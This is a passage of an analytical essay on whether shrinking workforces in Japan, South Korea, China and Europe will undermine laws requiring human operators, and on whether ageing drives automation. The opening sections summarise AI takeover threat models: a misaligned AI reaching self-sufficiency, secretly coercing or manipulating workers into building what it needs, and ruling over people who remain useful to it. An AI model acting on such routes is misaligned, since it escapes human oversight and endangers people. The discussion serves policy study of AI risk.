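# Demographic decline and labor shortages as pressure against rules that require human operators

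## What a human-operation mandate is, and why demography might undo it

A human-operation mandate is a law, licence condition or binding contract that requires a person to perform or supervise a task that a machine could do. Governments, regulators and unions have written such rules for trains, aircraft, container ports, nuclear plants and power grids, usually to prevent accidents or to protect jobs. Some writers on AI risk see another use for these rules. As long as power stations and ports cannot run without people, an AI system that wiped people out would also cut off its own electricity and spare parts, so a state might deliberately keep people in those jobs. But where the population is ageing and the workforce is shrinking, a government that cannot find enough operators has a reason to let machines take over.

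Suppose the law requires a power station to have a licensed operator in its control room at all times, meaning someone whom a regulator or recognised body has certified to run that kind of plant. This creates one post, but filling it takes several people, because a week has 168 hours and an operator on a 40-hour week covers less than a quarter of them, even before leave, training or sickness.

If software becomes able to run the station alone, the mandate starts to have a cost. That cost is the sum of the wages the owner pays for a post it would otherwise have automated, the output it loses whenever the post stays empty and the station has to stop, and any other benefits of automation it forgoes, such as one system running twenty stations together. A mandate is credible if others, including the station's owner, expect the state to keep and enforce it after it has become expensive. An owner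 who expects the rule to lapse in ten years will order equipment that needs no operator and stop training new operators.

A human chokepoint is narrower than a mandate. It is a physical task that critical infrastructure cannot run without and that the rules reserve for people, so that AI systems stay dependent on them. The operator's work in the example is a chokepoint only if the station stops when she leaves. If the owner has installed software that could do her work and she only watches it, the law has preserved a job and perhaps a safeguard against error, but an AI system that ignored the law could run the station without her. People can also come to depend on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how heavy delegation to AI could erode people's real influence. People may keep legal authority over a system that they can no longer do without.

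### The safety case for chokepoints

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) proposed calling AI systems self-sufficient once they could provide everything that computers need to keep running. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that sustain them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

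Just to keep running, the systems would have to repair and eventually replace the grid and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers, turn the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power plants. Cotra thinks today's systems clearly cannot do this.

Cotra tracks the milestone because of its link to extinction. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of people, would destroy itself along with everyone else if it killed the last person before reaching self-sufficiency. The milestone depends on deployment as well as capability, so a law could delay it by restricting deployment. Cotra imagines a world where an AI could run the whole industrial chain but people still build and maintain the power plants by hand. If everyone in that world died, the AI systems might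 fail to build robots quickly enough to save the grid, although she adds that they might find a creative way round the problem. Human chokepoints would deliberately keep the world in that condition.

Cotra also describes two limits to this protection. AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing some people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. They might also take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Dependence therefore protects people better against extinction than against subjugation, because a ruler who needs workers has more reason to keep them alive than to keep them free.

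The number of people required also matters. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, discusses an arrangement in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. Cotra worries that once AI systems need only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough, though she and Lee disagree widely about how low the number could go.

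### When AI might stop needing people

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee puts the chance of one existing within twenty years at under 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that one will never exist.

Lee draws on the example of Starship's sidewalk robots, which he watched deliver lunches at George Mason University six years before the interview. He wrote then that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though he saw no need for a breakthrough in hardware. Even with a prototype that matched the human body, he would expect another ten to twenty years before the world had 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies. A robot is not worth buying if it goes back to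 the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. He expects firms to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. He also points to tacit knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra suspects that poor control software holds humanoid robots back more than poor hardware does. Manufacturers already build thousands or tens of thousands of them a year, so robots would be available for better AI to control. She expects AI companies' demand for chips to make automating chip factories very profitable, and she thinks AI systems could learn tacit knowledge by training on the work or by trial and error. She doubts that legal barriers, cultural resistance or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by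 more than a couple of years once the capability exists.

If Lee is right, the limits of robots will keep people working in mines and power plants for decades without any mandate. On Cotra's forecast, mandates would have to block profitable machines as early as the 2030s to keep them there.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar fill in what might happen on the way. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, they divide the automation of physical work into three stages:

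- **AI-directed human labor.** People still do the physical work, wearing sensors and following instructions from AI in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that output could rise about tenfold: a factor of two from workers who come closer to the best of today's, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers who move into manual jobs.
- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines replace the workers and can build more of themselves. At first the stock of robots might double in about a year.
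- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build a wide range of structures, and doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days.

A human chokepoint would block the move from AI-directed labor to autonomous factories in the industries it covered. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this when they say that people may choose not to fully automate physical labor. But their account of AI-directed labor should also worry anyone who relies on chokepoints, because in it people fill every position while AI does the thinking.

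### Dependence as a source of political power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a different argument for keeping people necessary, one that doesn't involve an AI turning on anyone. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they cannot function without human participation. David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." States have needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and on this account that need pushed rulers towards public education and wider political rights. For comparison, the paper cites rentier states, which live on revenues such as oil and can be less responsive to their populations.

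Mandates would have to achieve more under this argument. Even if a small corps of grid operators could keep AI systems dependent on people, it would do little to restore a tax base or a mass army. Kulveit and colleagues list rules requiring human oversight among the possible remedies, but without much confidence. The more value such rules give up, the stronger the incentive to evade them. They also work badly unless many countries adopt them, since countries that decline the gains from AI may fall behind those that accept them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, though perhaps as important steps towards a more durable solution.

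In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes AI that can do the cognitive work people do, and no other new technology. Physical output would then double about once a year, so a two-year lead would mean four times the production. He expects regulation to slow this down, but construction would move to the next state or country that allowed it. He argues that physical production has always been limited because nobody can manufacture new workers, and that automation would remove this limit. A country with few people and automated industry could then field far more firepower than a much more populous country without it, so a country running short of young people would give up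 a great deal by refusing to automate.

### Mandates for safety, for jobs and for limiting AI

Existing mandates mostly have one of two purposes. Safety mandates keep a person at the controls because regulators do not yet trust the machine, or want someone present when it fails. Job mandates protect employment, and unions often win them by bargaining. A mandate to limit AI would have a third purpose, which is to keep AI systems dependent on people.

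No government appears to have enacted a mandate of that last kind, though the best available survey covers only the United States and cannot rule out an example elsewhere. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, Khan (2026) reviews American laws and bills that require a "human in the loop", meaning some human part in a decision or process that a machine could otherwise handle. Virginia passed a law in 2025 against leaving critical criminal-justice decisions to AI without human involvement, and Washington now requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. The purposes Khan reports are public trust, protection against machine error, and jobs. She describes none of the measures as a way to keep AI dependent on people. The nearest is California's SB 1011, still a bill in her account, which would give workers in critical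 infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model but would not make the plant depend on them.

Some proposals would limit AI by requiring human involvement. In *Keep the Future Human*, for example, Anthony Aguirre argues for building AI as a controllable tool, with people staying deeply and centrally involved in what AI systems do and not delegating key decisions. His proposal covers how to design and use AI, but barely addresses who should staff facilities such as substations.

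Human-operation mandates have so far been rules about accidents and jobs, so their track record applies only partly to rules meant to limit AI. A safety mandate loses its justification once the machine is shown to be safer than the person. An employer can buy out a job mandate by compensating the workers it protects, and when labor is scarce those workers can find other jobs more easily. A mandate to limit AI would have to survive under these same conditions, when the machine is better and cheaper and displaced workers have other work to go to. But it might have a national security justification, which few crew-size rules have.

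### The argument from demography

The claim that ageing will undo human-operation mandates rests on five premises.

1. **Workforces shrink.** The working-age population, meaning people aged 15 to 64, falls for decades in countries that would have to staff human chokepoints, and neither immigration nor later retirement makes up the loss.
2. **Scarcity induces automation.** Firms and governments automate because labor has become scarce or dear, and not only because the technology has improved. The name for this is induced automation.
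3. **The shortage reaches the posts that matter.** A national decline has to show up in the eligible pool, the people who hold the licence, citizenship, clearance, age and health that a post requires. A country could lose millions of workers and still have a queue for a few thousand well-paid control-room jobs.
4. **Shortage makes mandates costly.** Employers have to raise wages to fill the posts, or plants and ports lose output while posts stay empty, or the gains forgone by not automating grow.
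5. **Costly mandates do not last, or nobody believes that they will.** Governments repeal them, grant exemptions or let one person watch several sites from a distance. Or the rule stays on the books while owners and rival states plan for its end.

Demography threatens mandates only if all five hold. Even if one were false, mandates could still be at risk, because a government with plenty of young workers might drop the rule if a machine were much cheaper than a person.

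## How fast the workforces of Japan, South Korea, China and Europe are shrinking

Population figures strongly support the first premise, that workforces will shrink for decades. The UN expects the working-age population to fall between 2023 and 2050 by 35% in South Korea, 28% in Italy, 26% in Japan and 24% in China, and to grow by 4% in the United States. These percentages overstate the loss of workers so far, because employment can rise while the working-age population falls, as happened in Japan throughout the 2010s.

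| | Aged 15–64 in 2023 (millions) | 2040 | 2050 | Change to 2050 | People 65+ per 100 aged 15–64 | Children per woman, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 73.1 | 62 | 53.9 | −26% | 51 | 1.15 |
| South Korea | 36.6 | 29 | 23.7 | −35% | 28 | 0.75 |
| China | 982.9 | 859 | 745.3 | −24% | 23 | about 1 |
| Germany | 53.5 | 47 | 44.3 | −17% | 35 | 1.35 |
| Italy | 37.9 | 31 | 27.1 | −28% | 39 | 1.18 |
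| Poland (all ages) | 36.6 | 35 | 32.9 | −10% | 32 | 1.10 |
| EU (from 2025) | 287 | 269 | 257 | −10% | 34 | 1.34 |
| United States | 223.2 | 229 | 232.3 | +4% | 29 | 1.6 |

The country figures for ages 15 to 64 come from the UN's 2024 projections, as reported in *Working age population, 15-64 years old* (2026), a table from the Japanese labor research institute JILPT. The 2040 column is approximate. For single countries, it shows the midpoint between the 2030 and 2050 projections.

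The EU row starts from the 63.6% of the EU's 450.6 million people who were of working age in January 2025, a share from Travel Trade Cyprus' *Median age in the EU increased by 2.1 years since 2015*. It then subtracts 1.2 million people a year, the average loss to 2050 in the European Commission's *Demographic transformation in the EU* (2026), which also supplies the fertility rates for Japan and the EU. South Korea's dependency ratio is an IMF estimate (2025), and those for Japan and the United States are calculated from the shares of older people that the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) published in August. China's fertility rate is from MacroMicro's *Demography is Destiny*, which draws on UN data. The other ratios and fertility rates are rounded from national and Eurostat statistics.

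Poland's row shows its whole population, which Eurostat (2025) put at 36.6 million in January 2024. IntelliNews' *Poland's population set to fall by 31.6% by 2100, Eurostat says* gives the projection of 32.9 million for 2050. The working-age population will shrink faster than the total because Poland is ageing quickly. Pension Policy International's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* reports that the OECD expects the number of people over 65 per 100 aged 20 to 64 to rise by more than 25 in Poland and by almost 50 in South Korea by 2050.

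Draudt Vejares (2025) cites a less severe projection for South Korea, of 25.9 million people of working age in 2050. That is 2.2 million more than the UN's projection, but still 31% below the 2016 level. Bruegel (2025), a think tank in Brussels, expects the working-age population to decline in 22 of the 27 EU member states by 2050, and total population to fall most sharply in the east and south.

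### The timing differs by country

Germany's working-age population falls by about 560,000 a year between 2023 and 2030, and then by about 260,000 a year until 2050. China's decline speeds up instead, from about 1.6 million a year until 2030 to more than 11 million a year after that.

The decline in Japan's working-age population has slowed somewhat for now. The number of people aged 15 to 64 fell by only about 260,000 a year between 2021 and 2025, according to the OECD series in FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026). The total population fell by 3.1 million between the 2020 and 2025 censuses, to 123.05 million, according to the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *News Bulletin June 25, 2026* (2026). The UN projections imply that the working-age population will shrink by 800,000 a year in the 2030s and 2040s.

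Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to do without people within ten years. If she is right, China would have to decide on rules requiring human operators before most of its workforce decline, so the pressure would come more from forecasts than from unfilled jobs. Germany would have to decide just after its steepest decline. If Lee's median estimate of fifty years is right, every country in the table except the United States would be well into its decline before the question became urgent.

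### Why births have already settled most of it

Everyone who will be 20 or older in 2046 is alive now. A government can still admit immigrants or change how many of these people work, but it can't increase the number who were born in the country.

Adnkronos' *Japan Child Population Down for 45th Straight Year* (2026) reports that Japan had 3.09 million children aged 12 to 14 in spring 2026 and 2.13 million aged 0 to 2. The older group will be 20 to 22 in 2034, and the younger group will be that age in 2046. Employers will therefore have 31% fewer people of that age to recruit from, before accounting for migration and a small number of deaths.

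If Japan's power companies, railways and ports recruited one in every thousand people aged 20 to 22, they would get 3,090 trainees from the older group and 2,130 from the younger one. To keep the intake at 3,090, they would have to recruit one in every 690 people from the younger group, while competing with hospitals, the army and every other employer. Even if births doubled next year, the extra children would not start turning 20 until 2047.

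Retirements make the imbalance worse. Births in what is now the EU peaked at 6.8 million in 1964, and the people born that year will turn 65 in 2029. The largest recent birth cohort, the 4.68 million born in 2008, will turn 21 the same year. Only 3.55 million children were born in 2024. The European Commission notes that where fertility has long been low, a rise would take decades to change a country's age structure. South Korea's fertility rate has risen slightly from 0.72 in 2023, but even a full recovery would come too late to enlarge the workforce of the 2030s.

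### More people at work in a smaller population

The labor force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, including people over 65. It can grow while the working-age population shrinks if a larger share of people work or people retire later.

Japan is a difficult case for the first premise. Its working-age population fell by 8.3 million between 2010 and 2023, but the number of people in work rose from about 63 million to about 67 million, according to the government's Labour Force Survey. Women accounted for most of the increase. The number of workers aged 65 and over rose from under 6 million to more than 9 million, and the number of foreign workers from about 650,000 to 2 million. Many of the new jobs were part-time, so hours grew less than headcount, and part-time workers may be little help in staffing a control room overnight. Still, Japan's age structure in 2010 did not mean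 that it would soon run out of workers.

Japan would find it hard to repeat this. With 53.9 million people of working age (15 to 64) in 2050, it would need 13 million workers over 65 to keep 67 million people in work, even if everyone of working age had a job. If only 80% of the working-age group had jobs, roughly today's rate, Japan would need about 24 million workers over 65, well over half of its population that age in 2050.

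South Korea's experience has been similar, but on a smaller scale. The OECD's (2025) country note shows the working-age population falling from 36.64 million in 2020 to 35.62 million in 2024, or about 255,000 a year. South Korea's employment rate rose from 68.8% to 69.7% between early 2023 and early 2025. This increase added about 320,000 workers, offsetting roughly nine-tenths of the 350,000 or so that two years of population decline would have removed. After 2030, the working-age population will shrink by an average of about 520,000 a year, and the employment rate would have to rise by about a percentage point every year to keep the number of workers steady.

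In the EU, rising employment among older people has done much to sustain the workforce. From 2016 to 2025, the employment rate among people aged 55 to 64 rose by 13.5 percentage points for women, to 60.8%, and by 12.2 points for men, to 72.3%.

### What later retirement, immigration and women's employment could still cover

The next table gives a rough idea of the scale. The third column assumes that people work until 70 instead of 65, at the same rate as younger adults. This would add five one-year age groups to the fifty between 15 and 64, or about a tenth of the 2050 working-age population. The last column spreads the whole loss evenly over the period to show how many additional working-age migrants would offset it.

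| | Loss of people aged 15–64 by 2050 (millions) | Share covered by five more working years | Extra migrants a year to cover all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19.2 | 28% | 710,000 |
| South Korea | 12.9 | 18% | 480,000 |
| China | 237.6 | 31% | 8.8 million |
| Germany | 9.2 | 48% | 340,000 |
| Italy | 10.7 | 25% | 400,000 |
| EU | 30 | 86% | 1.2 million |

The retirement figures could be too high or too low. People in their late sixties will outnumber the average younger age group, which increases the number who could keep working, but a smaller share of them will be able or willing to. Later retirement would also add fewer workers in countries where many older people already work. About half of Japanese people aged 65 to 69 have jobs. South Koreans retire later than the normal age, men by 3.4 years and women by 5.4, according to the OECD.

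Germany is raising its pension age to 67 by 2031. China can raise its retirement ages by more because they were very low. In September 2024 its legislature voted to raise them over fifteen years, starting in January 2025, from 60 to 63 for men, from 55 to 58 for women in office jobs, and from 50 to 55 for other women. Because all of these ages are below 65, the reform can increase the share of the working-age population that works, but not the size of that population. Each man could work three more years, and each woman three to five. With about 20 million Chinese people in each year of age, half of them women, the reform could add at most 60 to 80 million workers, or between a quarter and a third of the loss of working-age people by 2050. The true gain will be smaller, since many people of that age already work on farms or in informal jobs.

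Immigration can't do much for China. Its projected loss of 238 million people equals more than three-quarters of the world's international migrants, who numbered 304 million in 2024 according to the UN. Immigration could do more for Germany, which had a net inflow of about 430,000 people in 2024. But the projections already assume continued immigration, so the 340,000 in the table would have to come on top of that. Japan's net inflow was about 340,000 in the year to October 2024, and it has opened more occupations to foreigners, including truck driving.

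The effect of migration is clearer in the EU figures. In 2024, 4.2 million people moved to the EU from outside and 1.6 million left. Without net migration, the working-age population would fall by 2.4 million a year up to 2050, twice as fast as in the main projection. Migration therefore already offsets half the loss, and its contribution would have to roughly double to offset the rest. Eurostat (2026) includes some response to labor scarcity in its main projection, adding immigrants equal to 10% of the fall in any year when the working-age population shrinks. A separate test raises non-EU immigration by a third. If the benefit grew in proportion, this would reduce the remaining loss by about 400,000 people of working age a year, or a third.

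The annual numbers in the table are too low to keep a country's workforce steady, because migrants also age. Someone who arrives at 40 in 2025 will be 65 in 2050. New arrivals may also lack the citizenship or clearance that a power station job requires.

Raising women's employment would help most where it is furthest below men's. In the EU, 70.8% of women and 80.8% of men have jobs, and 37.9 million women between 20 and 64 are outside the labor force. If women took part at the same rate as men, that would nearly halve the effect of ageing on the EU labor force by 2070. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, also modelled an optimistic scenario in which everyone in the EU took part at the Swedish rate, and the labor force shrank by 5.9 million between 2025 and 2070, instead of 33.2 million at current rates. The Commission warns that people now outside the labor force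 may be less productive on average and need a lot of support to find work.

South Korea's employment rate is more than ten percentage points higher for men than for women. Narrowing that gap by ten points would add about 1.2 million workers in 2050, but at today's employment rate the country would lose about 9 million. If people also worked five years longer, the two changes would cover roughly a third of the decline. Covering the rest would require more than 300,000 extra working-age migrants a year.

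The EU could therefore prevent most of its workforce decline if its member states adopted policies that a few of them already have, and Germany might be able to as well. South Korea and China almost certainly can't, and Japan already employs much of its reserve of potential workers. The argument that labor shortages put pressure on rules requiring human operators is strongest for East Asia.

### Forecasts of the worker gap

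In its 2025 review of employment and social developments, the European Commission expects the EU workforce to shrink by 18.8 million by 2050 at current education levels. If the share of graduates rose by ten percentage points, the fall would be 13.5 million, because graduates tend to stay in work longer. South Korea could lose more than a quarter of its labor force by 2050, according to *South Korea's Rapid Aging Doesn't Have to Be Economic Destiny* (2025), an IMF article in Global Issues. The OECD (2025) expects the working-age population to fall by 8% across its member countries by 2060, and by more than 30% in a quarter of them.

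The OECD's *Employment Outlook* (2025) also argues that employing more women, healthy older people and regular migrants could largely offset the damage to growth in GDP per person. But even if GDP per person keeps growing, a country could still have far fewer people to recruit as operators.

Estimating unfilled jobs from these figures also requires a forecast of demand for labor, because a smaller population buys less and needs fewer trains and less electricity, although an older one needs more care. The Recruit Works Institute, which belongs to a Japanese recruitment company with a commercial interest in the subject, made such an estimate in 2023. It predicted that Japan would be short of about 3.4 million workers in 2030 and 11 million in 2040. The estimate depends on how much labor one thinks Japan will want. Japan is also unlikely ever to have 11 million vacancies at once, because employers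 would raise pay, cut services or buy machines long before then.

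## Whether ageing causes automation

The second premise is that employers who run short of workers will automate. The evidence from factories mostly supports this. Countries that aged faster also installed more robots, and differences in wealth, schooling or industry do not seem to explain the link. The size of the effect is less certain, and hardly any of the evidence comes from jobs that the law reserves for people.

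Ageing countries also tend to be rich and good at engineering, so they might have many robots for those reasons instead. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) tried to separate the effect of ageing from these other influences. They built a model of why ageing should lead firms to automate, then tested it on data from dozens of countries.

### How scarce workers make machines pay

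The model divides the workforce in two. Middle-aged workers, a group that here includes everyone from 21 to 55, do production tasks such as welding and assembly, which take strength and dexterity. Older workers do support tasks such as office work and sales. In reality people lose the ability to do manual work gradually, but a sharp split keeps the model simple. If L is the number of middle-aged workers and S the number of older ones, ageing is a rise in the older share, φ:

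φ = S / (L + S)

As φ rises, production workers become scarce relative to everyone else and their wage, W, goes up. A firm then compares the cost of a worker with P, the cost of renting a machine. A stands for how much a worker gets done relative to the machine. The firm automates a task when

W / A > P

or, in words, when a person costs more than a machine for the same amount of work. Suppose a welding robot costs $32 an hour and works as fast as a welder, so that A is 1. At a wage of $30 the firm keeps the welder. If ageing pushes the wage up to $35, it rents the robot. If the welder worked twice as fast as the robot, the wage would have to pass $64 before the firm switched.

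None of this helps a firm if nobody has invented the machine, so the model also covers invention. Suppliers earn more from a new machine when it replaces expensive labor. A higher W therefore leads them to automate tasks that no machine could do before, and θ, the share of production tasks that machines can do, goes up:

φ rises → W rises → θ rises, and more firms adopt the machines

Acemoglu and Restrepo expect ageing to increase automation most in industries that depend heavily on middle-aged workers and in those that are easiest to automate. New machines also displace some workers, which can hold wages down, but in their model middle-aged workers still end up with higher wages than before the population aged.

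A human-operation mandate blocks the last step of this process, because the owner may not use the machine however high W rises. Ageing therefore cannot cause adoption, but it does widen the gap between W / A and P, which is what the owner loses on every hour that a person works instead of the machine.

### What the country data show

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014, using counts of industrial robots from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association. They measured ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025, using a forecast for 2025, in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. They looked ahead to 2025 because a robot lasts about twelve years, so a firm buying one has to consider its future workforce.

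The average country went from 0.63 robots per thousand industrial workers to 3.47. In the half of the sample that aged faster, the figure rose from 0.87 to 5.05, and in the other half from 0.40 to 1.90. The speed of ageing alone statistically accounts for about 35% of the variation between countries in how many robots they added, though this does not mean that ageing caused 35% of the robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo then controlled for region, income, population, schooling and the initial age mix. In their estimates, a ten-percentage-point increase in the ageing measure is associated with about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers over the period. Faster ageing would explain about half of Germany's lead over the United States in robot adoption.

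Causation could also run the other way, since a country with booming factories may attract young immigrants and so age more slowly. To deal with this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984. Neither the robots of the 2000s nor later migration affected those birth rates. The estimated effect hardly changed, rising from 0.73 to 0.78 on the paper's scale.

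A country's birth rates might still reflect some lasting trait, such as its institutions, that also encourages the use of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore compared two periods within each country, 1993 to 2005 and 2005 to 2014, to test whether it added robots faster when it aged faster. The estimate was 0.92, with a standard error of 0.48, so the result of this stricter test is consistent with the main result but adds little certainty.

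Ageing before 1990 did not predict robot adoption, but ageing expected between 2015 and 2025 predicted it just as well as ageing that had already happened. Firms seem to buy machines for the workforce they expect to have. Owners of ports and power plants could therefore start pressing for exemptions from rules that require human operators well before they have trouble filling jobs, particularly in China, where most of the demographic decline is still to come.

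Faster-ageing countries also imported more automatic welding machines and numerically controlled machine tools, which follow programmed instructions. They did not import more manual tools, vending machines or computers. This pattern fits a shortage of production workers better than a general preference for technology.

Faster ageing is also associated with more robotics invention and exports. A country ageing faster than another by as much as Germany is than the United States would be expected to have 24% more robotics patents, relative to all patents, and roughly twice the robot exports. Germany and Japan made over 80% of the robots installed worldwide in 2017. A country with plenty of young workers can therefore buy machines that other countries developed because they had too few. Even in the United States, rules requiring human operators would come under pressure from equipment designed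 for Japan.

### Doubts about the size of the effect

The estimates changed considerably before publication. In the working-paper version of *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) attributed close to 40% of the variation between countries to ageing. But they linked a ten-point increase in ageing to only 0.9 extra robots per thousand workers, and estimated that German demographics would close only a quarter of the gap in robot adoption between the United States and Germany. In the published version, ageing explains a slightly smaller share of the variation, but its estimated effect is nearly twice as large. One difference is that the working paper counted middle age from 26 instead of 21. Both versions find a substantial effect, but the published figures of 1.6 robots and 50% are not precise.

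The main comparison also leaves out Japan, the oldest large country, because the robotics federation counted other kinds of machinery as robots there until 2000, which makes the Japanese series inconsistent over time. The analysis of exports does include Japan. South Korea is included in the main comparison, but it aged fastest and added the most robots, and a single extreme case can create a pattern. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that limiting South Korea's influence makes some estimates smaller but leaves a clear effect.

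Their evidence within the United States depends more on the statistical method. They had no count of robots for each area, so they looked at which of 722 local labor markets, called commuting zones, had a robot integrator, a firm that installs and maintains robots. About 20% did. Using past birth rates to predict ageing, they found that a ten-point increase in ageing raised the chance of having an integrator by about 6.5 percentage points. The same comparison using actual ageing gives only 1.5 points, and with fewer controls the relationship is slightly negative. Their explanation is that people move between American towns far more readily than between countries, so a town's age mix partly depends on how well its economy is doing. That is plausible, but the American result then depends on the assumption that old birth rates affect the use of robots only through age.

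Economists also disagree about which demographic change matters. In 2017, Ana Abeliansky and Klaus Prettner linked automation to slower population growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo find no link between population growth and robot adoption once they account for the age mix. If they are right, the loss of working-age people in East Asia matters less for automation than the ratio of older to younger adults, though in South Korea and China the working-age population is shrinking while that ratio rises.

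Their account also makes later retirement look less useful, because few people in their late sixties would take up welding or line repair.

### Sudden losses and gains of workers

Ageing is slow and happens alongside many other changes, so its effects are hard to isolate. A change in immigration rules can add or remove workers within a year or two, for reasons that have little to do with technology.

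From 1942 the United States admitted Mexican men for seasonal farm work under the bracero programme. The government ended the programme in 1964, excluding almost half a million workers, in the hope that farmers would raise pay and hire Americans. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had employed few or none. They could not detect any gain in farm wages or employment for American workers from ending the programme. Farms instead adopted mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that were easier to mechanise.

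Tomatoes are the best-known example. Engineers in California had already developed a harvester, and within a few years of the programme's end the state's growers were using machines for nearly all processing tomatoes. Where no machine was ready, as with asparagus, growers tended to produce less. A labour shortage can therefore lead to quick automation when the technology already exists, even without a visible jump in wages.

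A station owner under a mandate is in much the same position as the asparagus growers, because the law makes the machine unavailable. Station owners and grid operators also have less room to adjust than farmers, who can plant something else.

Other cases point the same way. In an earlier study, Lewis found that metalworking and equipment plants adopted more automation in American cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants during the 1980s. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri used a model of American farming to argue that stagnant wages slowed the spread of tractors before 1940.

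German evidence covers invention as well as adoption. In the 1990s and 2000s the authorities assigned ethnic German immigrants from eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union to particular regions, so the newcomers did not simply settle where jobs were plentiful. Alexander Danzer, Carsten Feuerbaum and Fabian Gaessler found that larger inflows of workers reduced automation patenting in a region. The effect was strongest about two years after arrival and appeared only in industries with many low-skilled workers.

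These studies strengthen the case that scarcity itself causes automation, because they do not rely on comparisons between countries. However, they cover sudden changes in the number of young, mostly low-skilled workers. A power company that sees retirements coming fifteen years ahead has time to train replacements or to plan for a plant without operators.

### Why South Korea and China do not settle the question

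Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, is the usual measure of how automated a country's factories are. The figures below for Italy come from Innovation Post's *Nelle fabbriche italiane più robot della media UE*. The rest come from three International Federation of Robotics releases: *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, and *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026).

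| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 770 | 818 | 873 |
| Germany | 429 | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 419 | 446 | 452 |
| United States | 295 | 307 | 323 |
| Italy | – | 237 | 246 |
| EU | 219 | 231 | 240 |
| China | 470 | 166 | 193 |
| World | 162 | 132 | 152 |

The swings for China and South Korea show how much the measure depends on the count of workers. China's figure fell from 470 to 166 because the federation adopted updated employment data from the national statistics bureau, not because factories scrapped many robots. South Korea's figure fell by an eighth in 2025, probably for a similar reason, since its factories installed another 30,000 robots that year. Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1000 employees* lists different national sources of employment data for several countries, so small gaps between them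 mean little. Density can also rise because factories lay people off. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoided this problem by dividing by each country's 1990 employment throughout.

Age alone would not produce this ranking. Italy has more older people per worker than Germany but about half its robot density. Japan is far older than South Korea but has less than half its robot density. The federation links South Korea's lead to its electronics and car industries, the two largest buyers of robots. A country that specialised in those industries would have many robots whatever the age of its population.

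Industrial structure is unlikely to explain the whole international pattern, because faster-ageing countries installed more robots even when Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the same industries across 58 countries. A ten-point increase in ageing was associated with 0.25 more robot installations a year per thousand workers in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which depend heavily on middle-aged workers, but only 0.05 more in textiles.

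In South Korea, though, robot installations have stayed at around 31,000 a year since 2019 even as the working-age population has shrunk, according to InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026), a Greek summary of the federation's annual report. The federation thinks demand may pick up in 2027 as car makers begin new investments. Korean factories may already have automated most of what today's robots can do, in which case further ageing would lead to few additional installations.

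In 2025, contrary to the demographic pattern, robot installations fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany and rose by 12% in the United States, which overtook Japan as the second-largest market. Orders in a single year depend heavily on the business cycle and on what car makers are building, so these figures are weak evidence against an effect that works over decades.

China is the hardest case to interpret. *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua published in Global Times, says China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total. The electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries took 72% of them. The International Federation of Robotics' *Roboterdichte*, a German-language release, says China's robot density rose 147% between 2020 and 2025. China's working-age population fell by well under 1% a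 year over the same period.

The federation's president, Jane Heffner, attributes China's robot boom to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. Both her explanation and the demographic one could be true, since firms elsewhere have bought robots in anticipation of ageing and a government could promote them for the same reason. But a state that promotes robots for industrial power would probably have done so with a younger population too, and national totals cannot separate the two motives. China's boom is therefore poor evidence that ageing causes automation, although it shows how fast factories can automate when the state wants them to.

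### From factory robots to licensed posts

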